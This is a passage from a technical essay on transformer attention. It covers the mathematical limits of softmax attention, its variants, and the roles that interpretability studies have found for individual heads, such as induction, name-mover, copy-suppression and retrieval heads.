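They also prove that a finite vocabulary keeps the scores within fixed bounds however long the text gets. So in every head that can draw on the whole text, each weight must shrink toward zero as the text grows. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, averaged 5.69 across heads. A head with that gap can't give any token in the file a weight above 0.074, and at 100,000 tokens the limit would be 0.003. The largest gap in any head was 14.78, which keeps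 the limit above 0.5 until the text passes 2.6 million tokens.

A third result depends on the heads adding their outputs. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) writes the output of an attention-only network as a sum over paths, each of which goes through one head per layer or skips the layer. Twelve layers of twelve heads give $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion. The paper then proves that without the skips and the feed-forward layers, the vectors at all positions quickly converge to the same vector as layers are added, provided the learned matrices aren't too large. Each head outputs averages, and averaging makes vectors more alike. More similar vectors also produce more similar rows of weights, which speeds up the convergence in the next layer. Networks like this aren't used in practice, but the proof explains why a real transformer needs something besides attention,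 without relying on what any particular head has learned.

### Variants of the formula

Engineers have changed nearly every part of the formula. In this table, $x_j$ is the vector at the position a head draws from, and the middle column gives the number the head multiplies that position's value by.

| Variant | Multiplier on the value at $j$ | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $\text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^TW_Q^TW_Kx_j/\sqrt d\right)$ | Nothing; this is the standard form |
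| Cross-attention | $\text{softmax}_j\left(y_i^TW_Q^TW_Kx_j/\sqrt d\right)$ | The query comes from another text, $y$ |
| Additive scoring | $\text{softmax}_j\left(u^T\tanh(Wy_i+Ux_j)\right)$ | A small network replaces the dot product |
| Latent attention | $\text{softmax}_j\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d\right)$ | Heads build keys and values from a shared short vector, $c_j=W_Dx_j$ |
| Linear attention | $q_i\cdot k_j$ | No softmax |
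| Gated state-space layer | $(a_i\,a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1})\;q_i\cdot k_j$ | No softmax; older values fade |

Cross-attention is the same operation with a different source for its queries. Additive scoring, which the 2014 translation system used, is almost the same operation. Its tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1, so the scores can't exceed a limit set by $u$, and the bound on the weights still applies. But one can no longer multiply two matrices into a single QK circuit, because tanh is applied after the query and key terms are added.

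Linear attention is a bigger change. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 at *not*, *very* and *good*, and the values from the worked example, a linear head returns $2(1,0)+1(0,1)+0(2,2)=(2,1)$. The softmax head returned (0.85, 0.42). Raising the score at *good* lowers the softmax weight on *not*, but in the linear head the contribution from *not* stays at (2, 0). *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) describes this as a lack of competition between tokens. The advantage is cost. A linear head doesn't have to keep every key and value, because it can maintain one matrix of fixed size:

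$$S_i=S_{i-1}+k_iv_i^T,\qquad \text{output}_i=S_i^Tq_i$$

A state-space layer also carries a fixed-size state from token to token, but scales it down at each step. In a simple version, the update is $S_i=a_iS_{i-1}+k_iv_i^T$, where the gate $a_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the input. Substituting this rule into itself repeatedly gives the last row of the table. One can therefore print the layer's multipliers as a grid that looks much like an attention pattern. If the gates at *very* and *good* are both 0.5, the multipliers at *good* are 0.5 on *not*, 0.5 on *very* and 0 on *good*. Unlike attention weights, these multipliers can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. Each also depends on every gate between its two positions, whereas a softmax score depends only on the vectors at those positions.

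### Which property is essential

The table leaves three candidates for what makes something attention: learned matching of queries with keys, weights that sum to 1, and mixing that depends on the input.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained language models of about 500 million parameters, removing different properties of standard attention. Models with no mixing between positions did little better than chance on most tests of language understanding. Models that computed queries and keys from a fixed random input, so that the attention weights were the same for every text, kept over 92% of standard attention's average accuracy, though guessing alone scores about 40%. A version whose weights depended on the text scored about two points higher than these at predicting the last word of a passage. Another variant kept the softmax but gave each position a single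 score, from its own query and key, instead of matching positions with one another. It scored no better than guessing when every layer used it, but worked well when its layers alternated with standard ones.

So a language model needs mixing, though at least some of its layers can work without matching. But mixing can't be the defining feature of attention, because recurrent and convolutional networks do it too.

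Normalised weights have a better claim, since the bound on focus depends on them and they affect what a layer can compute. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) analyses a task whose answer depends on one token in a sequence. As the sequence gets longer, the error of the best linear layer approaches that of a trivial predictor, while a softmax layer can predict perfectly at any length. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a denoising task that two softmax heads can solve exactly but no network of linear attention layers can. The gap depends on the data, though. For Gaussian inputs, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention approaches a normalised linear version as prompts get longer.

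How the weights are normalised can also change what heads learn. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) tested a softmax that also uses other heads' scores, which breaks the independence in the third premise. On images of digits, each ordinary head learned a blend of several digits, while heads with the modified softmax learned clearly distinct digits.

Still, input-dependent mixing seems the best test of what counts as attention. Buzzard's *Transformer Attention* contrasts attention with a convolutional network, whose fixed weights let neighbouring inputs affect one another in the same way every time. In attention, the pattern of influence depends on the data, and this is true of every row of the table. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 instead would exclude a linear head that matches every query with every key, and would include a head that always averages the whole text.

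### Two heads that ignore the text

If a head's query matrix contains only zeros, every score is 0, so every weight in a row is the same. At *good*, the head gives each of the three tokens a weight of one third and returns (1, 1). The head satisfies the formula, but its weights don't favor any token over the others. Averaging the values of the tokens so far would give the same output.

The head as a whole might still be selective, because its value matrix could map every word except negations to zero. Its output would then indicate whether the text contained a negation, though in a text of 1,000 tokens a single *not* would contribute only a thousandth of its value. The attention pattern would show no sign of this selectivity.

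*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes similar heads in the first layer, which spread their weights broadly and produce stable summaries of the surrounding text.

A head whose weights depend only on distance might always draw on the previous token. At *good* it would put all its weight on *very*, and it would do the same if *very* were replaced by *banana*. This is selection in a weak sense, because the head favours one position over the others, but training fixed that choice and nothing in the text can change it. The head is in effect a convolution, since it applies the same weights to the same relative positions whatever tokens they hold.

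Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tested how many heads could work this way. Halfway through training a model with 144 heads, they chose the 36 whose patterns varied least between texts and froze their weights. Each frozen pattern combined a preference for certain distances, $\rho$, with a preference for certain absolute positions, $\alpha$, such as the first token:

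$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{\alpha(k)+\rho(i-k)}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the distance-only head, and setting both to zero gives the uniform one. After the rest of training, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 0.77% higher than that of a normal model. Freezing randomly chosen heads instead nearly doubled this increase. The deliberately chosen heads were closer to the uniform head than to the previous-token head. They gave 19% of their weight to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers.

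The experiment shows that a language model can still work when a quarter of its heads have attention weights that no word affects. It doesn't show that those weights were already independent of the text before the freeze, because the rest of the model kept learning afterward and could compensate. The attention formula allows a head's weights to depend on the text but doesn't guarantee that they will. If attention means input-dependent mixing, the frozen heads no longer do it, even though they started with the same formula as the rest.

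### Kernel smoothing and associative memory

Researchers also describe the equation in terms borrowed from other fields, which can make one operation look like several. Suppose someone wants to estimate the price of a house from past sales. They could average all the past prices and give more weight to houses that resemble theirs. Statisticians have had this method, kernel smoothing, since 1964. The kernel $K$ is a function that measures resemblance:

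$$\text{estimate}=\frac{\sum_j K(x_0,x_j)\,y_j}{\sum_j K(x_0,x_j)}$$

If $K$ is the exponential of a query–key score, this is exactly the attention formula. The new house supplies the query, the old houses supply the keys, and their prices are the values. Shalizi, who worked this out independently, credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing it first, in 2019. He calls the name "attention" "at best a joke" because every item gets some weight.

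*An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) uses a kernel that depends on the distance between query and key. The two versions agree when all keys have the same length, because

$$q\cdot k=\tfrac12\left(\lVert q\rVert^2+\lVert k\rVert^2-\lVert q-k\rVert^2\right)$$

and the softmax cancels any term that is the same for every key. The comparison with house prices does have a limit. A house resembles itself more than it resembles any other house, but a head's learned matrices may give *good* a higher score with *not* than with another *good*. "Resemblance" here means whatever training made the matrices measure.

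The other description treats attention as an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values and returns a value when given something like its key. It fits linear attention especially well. If the stored keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying the matrix $S$ by one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. Keys with 64 entries allow at most 64 such directions, so on a longer text, retrieving one value starts to bring back parts of others. A softmax head keeps every pair and returns a weighted average of the values, which the best match can dominate.

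These descriptions all refer to the same mechanism. Given the scores and values from the worked example, a kernel smoother and a softmax memory both return (0.85, 0.42), and they still agree if a key changes. Physicists can similarly describe one pendulum in terms of forces or energy. Two mechanisms differ only if they give different outputs for some input, as softmax and linear attention do. A new description does add new questions. Viewing attention as kernel smoothing leads one to ask how widely a head should average, and viewing it as memory leads one to ask how many key-value pairs it can store before they interfere.

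### When the variant matters

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *HydraHead* that a change of form doesn't affect all heads equally, even if they start with the same form. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 448 heads, prompts with a fact hidden in a long text. For each head, they swapped in the output it had produced on a prompt with a different answer and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer dropped. Only 29 heads made a difference of at least 1%, and 407 made a difference of less than 0.5%.

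Tan and colleagues then kept the softmax in a quarter of the heads and converted the rest to Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that fades old entries and corrects them. After retraining, accuracy at finding a single hidden item was 98.7% when they kept the softmax in the heads that had mattered most, 85.6% when they kept it in the same share of heads in every layer, and 59.4% when they chose heads at random across the whole model. The first method had some advantage because they ranked the heads on the same kind of task. But all three models had the same number of softmax heads, so the differences must come from what the heads had been doing.

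The outputs of the two kinds of head are also harder to combine than the third premise suggests. A softmax head can't return anything larger than its largest value, but a linear head has no such limit. In the last layer, the Gated DeltaNet outputs were up to 6.2 times as large as the softmax outputs. Without a step that put both on the same scale, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 85.1%.

Latent attention keeps the softmax, so its weights obey the same bound, but it may affect where some kinds of head form. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model in which the eight heads of each layer build their keys and values from a shared vector of 128 numbers, a quarter of the width of the residual stream. Each key also has a separate part for position, which bypasses the shared vector. They detected five induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the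 current token and draw on whatever followed it, and all five were in layer 12. Earlier work on standard attention found such heads in several layers, and S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for them to be in the same layer.

This result is worth following up, but the evidence is weak. S and colleagues trained one model, once, and had no standard model of the same size and training to compare it with, as they acknowledge. The five heads also put only 19% to 25% of their weight on the positions that define an induction head, while the best previous-token heads put over 94% on the positions that define their type, so a different cutoff might have produced a different count.

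S and colleagues also report that the shared vector carries content and discards position, but some positional information remains. From that vector alone, a simple classifier could place a token in the correct sixteenth of the text 21.7% of the time. They call this barely above chance, but chance is 6.25%. Position was easier to recover from the residual stream, where the classifier was right 37.2% of the time.

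### Is the form too general?

The main objection to the argument from shared form is that the form reveals almost nothing about what a head does. A student's final grade and a country's inflation rate are both weighted averages, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand either. The guarantees above limit every head, but they likewise don't help anyone tell a head that finds negations from one that tracks distance. By Boyd's standard, they wouldn't count toward a natural kind either.

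What heads draw on varies widely. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention weight of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by where it went. Excluding attention sinks, 18.4% of the weight went to content at least 65 tokens back, about as much to function words at that distance, and 7.2% to the current token. Copying, induction and following the structure of the text together accounted for about a tenth.

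The third premise also helps the objector. If heads simply add their outputs, then training optimizes their total, and many combinations of outputs can produce the right one. Two heads that contribute 3 and 2 do as well as two that contribute 5 and 0. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports this in transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The task fixed the heads' combined contribution for each factor but didn't require separate heads for separate factors. Even a correct account of one head may therefore describe a contribution that the task didn't require from that particular head.

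I think the objection succeeds against anyone who wants to infer a head's role from its form. But because all heads share a form, the same methods of analysis work on every one. Tan and colleagues ran one test on 448 heads, and Li and colleagues ranked 144 by a single measure of how much their patterns varied. Neither group needed to know beforehand what any of the heads did, or to assume that they all did the same thing.

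Which heads a method works on depends on which parts of the attention operation it uses. Swapping a head's output would work on every head in the converted Qwen model, because the head only has to add something to the residual stream. Reading a row of weights as shares of a fixed total requires the softmax, which only a quarter of that model's heads still have.

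## The roles found in attention heads

When researchers run the same tests on every attention head, they find heads that behave very differently. They describe these differences by assigning roles, where a role is what a head contributes to the model's computation, such as copying a repeated word. A claim about a role therefore covers both where a head draws information from and how its output affects later computation.

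Researchers use four kinds of evidence to assign a role to a head. They look at its attention pattern on chosen texts. They reduce the pattern to a score to compare all the heads in a model. They work out from the OV circuit what the head would write if it put all its weight on a given token. Finally, they ablate the head by removing its output, or replacing it with an average or with its output on another text, and measure what changes. No single kind is enough, because the pattern doesn't show what the head writes, the OV circuit doesn't show when the head writes it, and an ablation can show that the model depended on the head without showing how.

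Researchers described most of the well-known roles between 2021 and 2024, many of them first in models that are tiny by current standards. Several come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers label its heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10.

### The induction circuit

An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If *Mrs Dursley* appears early on and *Mrs* appears again later, the head raises the probability of *Dursley*. Call the two words A and B, so that the text runs A B ... A. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in different layers produce this behavior:

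1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer puts most of its weight on A, one place back. It writes a vector into the residual stream at B that amounts to "the token before this one was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A.
3. At B, the induction head forms its key from what the previous-token head wrote there, and largely ignores B itself. The query and key match, so B gets a large weight.
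4. The induction head's OV circuit reads the identity of B and writes a vector that makes B more likely as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because step 3 requires a key at B that depends on A, and in the first layer nothing has yet moved information from A to B. One head's output therefore shapes another head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. When the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head puts its attention weight on the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

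Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a small two-layer model. When they gave it a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right positions, so the heads could not have been relying on familiar phrases. The researchers also examined the learned matrices. An OV circuit rescales certain combinations of tokens without otherwise changing them, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. If these are positive, tokens tend to raise their own probability, as copying requires. Unlike the other heads, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both for copying and for the matching in step 3. This is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some token lower its own probability.

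Reading the matrices is much harder in a large model, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In copying, the head raises that token's logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. The definition does not specify the mechanism that produces these behaviors.

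According to Olsson and colleagues, the name "induction head" originally referred to a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together. That is close to Boyd's description of a natural kind, and the cluster recurs across models even though the attention formula doesn't guarantee it. Of the 34 models they studied, every one with more than one layer formed induction heads during a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Their advantage in predicting a text's 500th token over its 50th grew from less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error, to about 0.4.

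Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They blended each key with the key one place back, in a proportion $s$ that the model could learn:

$$k_j\ \leftarrow\ s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Olsson and colleagues also trained models in which each key mixes in the previous token's key. When B follows A, the key at B can then depend on A without help from an earlier head. With this change, even one-layer models, which otherwise learn little from context, showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their largest models, so their evidence there was mostly correlational.

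*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed every induction head from somewhat larger models that had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance performance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so something else in it must have been contributing. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

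### Name movers and inhibition heads

GPT-2 small completes *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* with *Mary*. On 100,000 sentences of this form, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

*Interpretability in the Wild* works backward from the model's output using path patching. This method runs the model on the original sentence but replaces what one head sends along one route through the network with what that head produced for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for *Mary* over *John* falls, information from that head must have been reaching the output by that route.

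Three heads in the last few layers had a large direct effect in favor of *Mary*. At the end of the sentence they gave the correct name an average weight of 0.59. To find out what they wrote, Wang and colleagues passed 1,000 name tokens through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name came out among the five most favored tokens. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They named these heads name movers. The role rests on a pattern, a score calculated from the OV circuit and an intervention. (Ablation alone would have understated it, because other heads partly compensate when the name movers are gone.)

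Name mover heads copy *Mary* rather than *John* because of four heads in earlier layers, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). At the end of the sentence, these four heads attend mainly to the second *John*, with an average weight of 0.51. Their output changes the name movers' queries and therefore where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection, the name movers shifted weight from *Mary* to the first *John*.

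The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on duplicate-token heads, which draw on an earlier copy of the current token, and on induction heads. At the second *John*, the induction heads draw on the word after the first *John*, as expected, but the circuit uses the position of the first *John* rather than treating that word as a prediction. Changing only the position information in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8%.

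The evidence is thinner for some classes of heads than for others. For the duplicate-token heads, Wang and colleagues had evidence from attention patterns and patching but didn't analyze the matrices for lack of time. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads draw on the positions they do. Replacing the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. If the heads avoid duplicated names, mentioning Mary twice as well should mislead the model. In tests of such sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

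### Copying and suppression

Two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, look like a defect on this one task because they make the model less likely to predict the correct name. Wang and colleagues found that they were like name movers in every respect except that they lowered the scores of the names they attended to. The heads had a copying score of 98% when the sign of their OV circuits was reversed.

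McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a better explanation for head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text. In the phrase *All's fair in love and*, earlier layers predict *love* as the next word because it has just occurred. At *and*, head 10.7 attends strongly to *love* and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for *war*.

Their case draws on all four kinds of evidence. In a sample of the predictions that the head improved most, 80% fit this description. In the OV circuit, 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary were among the ten tokens they themselves lowered most. For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues built a query from each token as if the model were predicting it, and 95.7% of the time the highest score went to the key for that same token. Finally, they removed everything head 10.7 did except copy suppression. They compared the resulting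 change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{kept}}$, with the change from removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}=76.9\%$$

That leaves nearly a quarter of the effect unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues don't predict exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word. But their result is stronger than one from a single kind of sentence, because it covers general text.

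The same operation can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose two heads each give *love* a weight of 0.6. With a weight of 1, one head's OV circuit would add 5 to the logit for *love* and the other's would subtract 5, so the heads contribute +3 and −3. Reversing the signs in one head's output matrix would give it the other's effect without changing any of its attention weights on that text. Someone who knows only that a head attends to *love* can't tell whether it makes the model more or less likely to repeat the word.

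An OV circuit can also write something other than the token it reads. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described heads that make the next item in a familiar order more likely, so attending to *Monday* favors *Tuesday*. They found such heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and larger models. They linked the behavior to "mod-10 features", which represent the remainder when a number is divided by ten, so 3, 13 and 23 share one. A copying head and a successor head could both put all their attention on *Monday* and differ only in what they write.

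### Retrieval from a long text

Wu and colleagues (2024) described retrieval heads, which copy a fact from somewhere in a long text into the answer. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes how these heads are identified. Researchers hide a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. Each time the model outputs a token from the needle, they check whether a head's largest attention weight is on that token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which this happens, averaged over 600 tests with different needles, text lengths and positions. Masking the 50 top-scoring heads cut performance on step-by-step reasoning tasks by up to 50%.

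A high score doesn't show that a head helped produce the answer. A copy-suppression head also attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to output, so it could score well while making that token less likely. The masking experiment shows that the top heads help as a group, but not that each one does.

Patel and colleagues found that a small change to the test picks out different heads. They put the needle in one language, usually English, had the model answer in another, and scored each head by whether it drew on the matching word in the needle's language. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 heads for German on this score were also among the top 15 for retrieval within German.

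Masking the top 25 heads of each sort also had different effects. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a multilingual reasoning benchmark fell from 29.3% to 12.1% without the retrieval heads and to 8.6% without the cross-language ones. Masking random heads left it at 25.5%. In Chinese, however, masking the ordinary retrieval heads lowered accuracy more than masking the cross-language ones. Testing in two languages at once showed that "retrieval head" covers more than one role.

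### How finely to cut a role

Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that raises the question of how finely to divide roles. In a rhyming text, the head attended strongly from *gleam*, at the end of a line, to the line break after *dream*. *Gleam* had not occurred before, so this can't be literal induction. Features for the "ee" sound accounted for the match. The most influential feature on the query side represented that sound at the end of a line, and the most influential one on the key side represented a line break following that sound. The OV circuit then read the line break and promoted another, just as it does in literal induction.

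Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. They found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as *aunt* and *uncle*, or the first items of two lists. An induction score that counts only repeated tokens doesn't reliably detect these heads.

Olsson and colleagues had found a related problem in a model with 13 billion parameters. One of its heads mostly repeated text word for word, another matched words in an English sentence with their French and German translations, and a third matched lines that followed the same abstract pattern. All three also behaved as induction heads on random tokens, so the definition put them in one class. Their prefix-matching scores were 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, but the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output further.

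Heads can also do the same job in different ways. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an induction circuit that works with positions and doesn't need a previous-token head. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies that position to the current token. The induction head's query then points to the position after it.

It makes sense to classify the two halves of a head separately, because the features that determine a weight may have little to do with what the head then writes:

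| Head | What earns a large weight | Effect of what it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Being one place back | Records which token came before |
| Literal induction head | Following an earlier copy of the current token | Raises the token it drew on |
| Rhyme-matching head | Being a line break after the same sound | Raises the token it drew on |
| Name mover | Being a name that S-inhibition heads haven't marked as repeated | Raises the token it drew on |
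| Copy-suppression head | Being the token the model already predicts | Lowers the token it drew on |

The rhyme-matching head, the name mover and the literal induction head belong together when heads are grouped by what they write, but all five heads differ in what earns a large weight. Predicting which line break the model will draw on requires the narrower grouping, by what earns the weight. A researcher who already knows where the weight is can use the broader grouping to predict its effect. Neither grouping is enough to determine what the rest of the model does with the output, as the induction heads in the name circuit show.

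### Programs in place of attention patterns

Researchers have found most roles by studying a few promising heads by hand. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe every head in four models with a short Python program. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories and gave a summary to a language model, which wrote a program to reproduce the patterns from the text alone. The language model revised each program once after seeing the program's errors. The 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 in total.

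Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between a program's weights, $\hat A$, and the head's actual weights, $A$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

The head in the worked example gave *not*, *very* and *good* weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program that predicted 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for that row would have an overlap of 0.74/1.26, or 59%.

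They then picked the best program for each head from the whole library. The mean overlap was 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% in Llama-3B (about 3 billion). Because the weights in every row sum to 1, an overlap of 69% means a program puts about 82% of the weight in the right places. An appendix gives lower means for the first two models, 61% and 67%, without explaining the difference. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, was much harder to fit.

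The best program for a head was almost always one written for another head. This was true of 99.9% of heads in TinyLlama, where the programs written for the heads themselves had a mean overlap of 28%, according to the appendix. So the library works partly because a few generic patterns fit many heads. Programs that put most of the weight on the first token dominated the early layers of GPT-2. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex.

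A program might match most of the weights but miss the ones that matter, so Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the models. They replaced the heads with the most overlap first. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity was as low as 16%. Freezing the same share of heads did far less harm to Li and colleagues' model, but that model could adapt afterward, whereas Hayes and colleagues' models had already finished training.

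In one of the replacement experiment's two controls, each head received a program from a different category, such as a syntactic program in place of a first-token one. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. This shows that the wrong weights do harm, but not that the right ones are needed, because a head that normally contributes nothing can ruin a prediction once it starts moving unrelated content. The categories also overlapped more than Hayes and colleagues had intended.

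The other control, deleting the same heads outright, is more informative. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested, so the programs preserved something useful. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement did equally well until about a quarter of the heads were removed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads with the best-fitting programs mostly draw on attention sinks. A one-line program can describe such a head almost perfectly, but deleting the head has little effect on the model's performance.

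Hayes and colleagues' broadest conclusion is that the programs almost completely capture what the heads they replace do. Their evidence is that the models did about as well as before on six question-answering benchmarks with 30–40% of their heads replaced by programs. But deleting heads had nearly the same effect on the benchmarks as replacing them until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. This weakens the conclusion, because over that range the benchmarks can't distinguish a program that captures a head's role from no head at all.

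Even a program that reproduced a head's attention weights perfectly would describe only half of the head, because the model's own matrices still determine what the head writes. If a copying head and a suppressing head had the same attention pattern, the same program would fit both. A program that takes only the text as input may also miss heads like the one in Haiku 3.5 that responded to Zambia-related features at the word *a*.

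### Average behavior and context

Another way to survey a whole model is to ask how much of a head's behavior follows from which tokens are present, whatever the particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, built a prediction of each head's output from averages. A token type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, so every *good* in every text belongs to one type. For a query of a given type, let $W_t$ be the average weight that the head gives type $t$ when it is present, and let $\mu_t$ be the average vector that the head moves from tokens of that type. If each type in a text occurs once, the predicted output is

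$$\hat z=\sum_t \hat A_t\,\mu_t,\qquad \hat A_t=\frac{W_t}{\sum_{t'}W_{t'}}$$

where both sums run over the types in the text. The order of the tokens makes no difference.

Suppose that, over many texts, the head in the worked example attends from *good* to *not*, *very* and *good* with average weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 when rescaled to sum to 1. With the usual value vectors, the predicted mix is (0.83, 0.67), and the actual mix was (0.85, 0.42). Adler and colleagues measure the deviation as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way. Here it is about 0.02, so the averages predict the direction of the output well.

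To rank all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they averaged both the actual and the predicted outputs over many texts before comparing them. Heads with known roles ended up far apart:

| Heads in GPT-2 small | Place in the ranking by deviation |
|---|---|
| Five that move information about position | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| Four that seem to move topics or parts of set constructions | 6, 8, 14, 16 |
| Three induction heads | 9, 15, 17 |
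| Five name movers, including backups | 11, 12, 13, 18, 20 |
| Three with no established role | 4, 10, 19 |
| Four previous-token heads | Near the bottom |
| Four duplicate-token heads | Near the bottom |

A head can rank low even when token types predict its weights poorly on individual texts. A previous-token head, for example, puts nearly all its weight on one token, while the prediction spreads the weight over the whole text. These errors average out over many texts, leaving only how often each type precedes another, which the averages already include. A high rank isn't a reliable sign of in-context learning, since the three highest-ranked heads move information about position.

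The method can also separate two causes of a deviation. A head may give tokens unusual weights, or the tokens it draws on may carry unusual content because earlier layers have added to them. Induction heads and name movers both copy, but they depend on context in different ways. Unusual weights accounted for most of the deviation in the induction heads, while unusual content mattered more in the name movers.

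Heads develop this dependence during training. Adler and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with the predictions in three Pythia models at different stages of training, wherever the query was one of the 1,000 most common token types. For roughly the first 100 training steps, this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text, although they were improving rapidly. The replacements then began to reduce accuracy, and the loss grew sharply during the transition in which Pythia models form induction heads. In the smallest model, a head's deviation had no detectable correlation with its induction score before the transition, but the correlation reached 0.71 at the transition.

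The ranking puts previous-token heads near the bottom and the induction heads they feed near the top. It separates duplicate-token heads from name movers in the same way. Adler and colleagues propose that retrieval from context generally works in two stages. Early heads label every position by a fixed rule, such as recording the previous token, and later heads use whichever labels the current text makes relevant. In the sequence A B ... A, an early head can record at B that A came before it, without any sign that A will return. The pattern fits both circuits, but they come from the same small model. When Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of the larger Gemma-2-2B, they found some of the same mechanisms but had no comparable catalog of known roles to check them against.

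## Whether one head has one role

Researchers usually find a head's role on a narrow set of texts, such as sentences about Mary and John or long documents with a planted fact. The head may do something else on other text, though a name like "name mover" or "retrieval head" suggests that it has the same role everywhere. Most text has neither feature, so a head with only that role would be idle most of the time. Someone who removed the head to stop one behavior could damage others without noticing.

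A head is monosemantic if it has one role and polysemantic if it carries out several unrelated behaviors. It is hard to tell which kind a given head is.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues examined what heads that earlier work had studied on a single task do on general text. One of them, in an early layer, helps the model keep track of line width by attending from the newline at the end of a line to the previous newline.

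On general text, the same head does two other things. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so *1776* becomes *1* and *776*. The head attends from *776* back to *1*. It also attends from a later part of a long word to an earlier part, for example from *ability* to *interpret* in *interpretability*. These three behaviors account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

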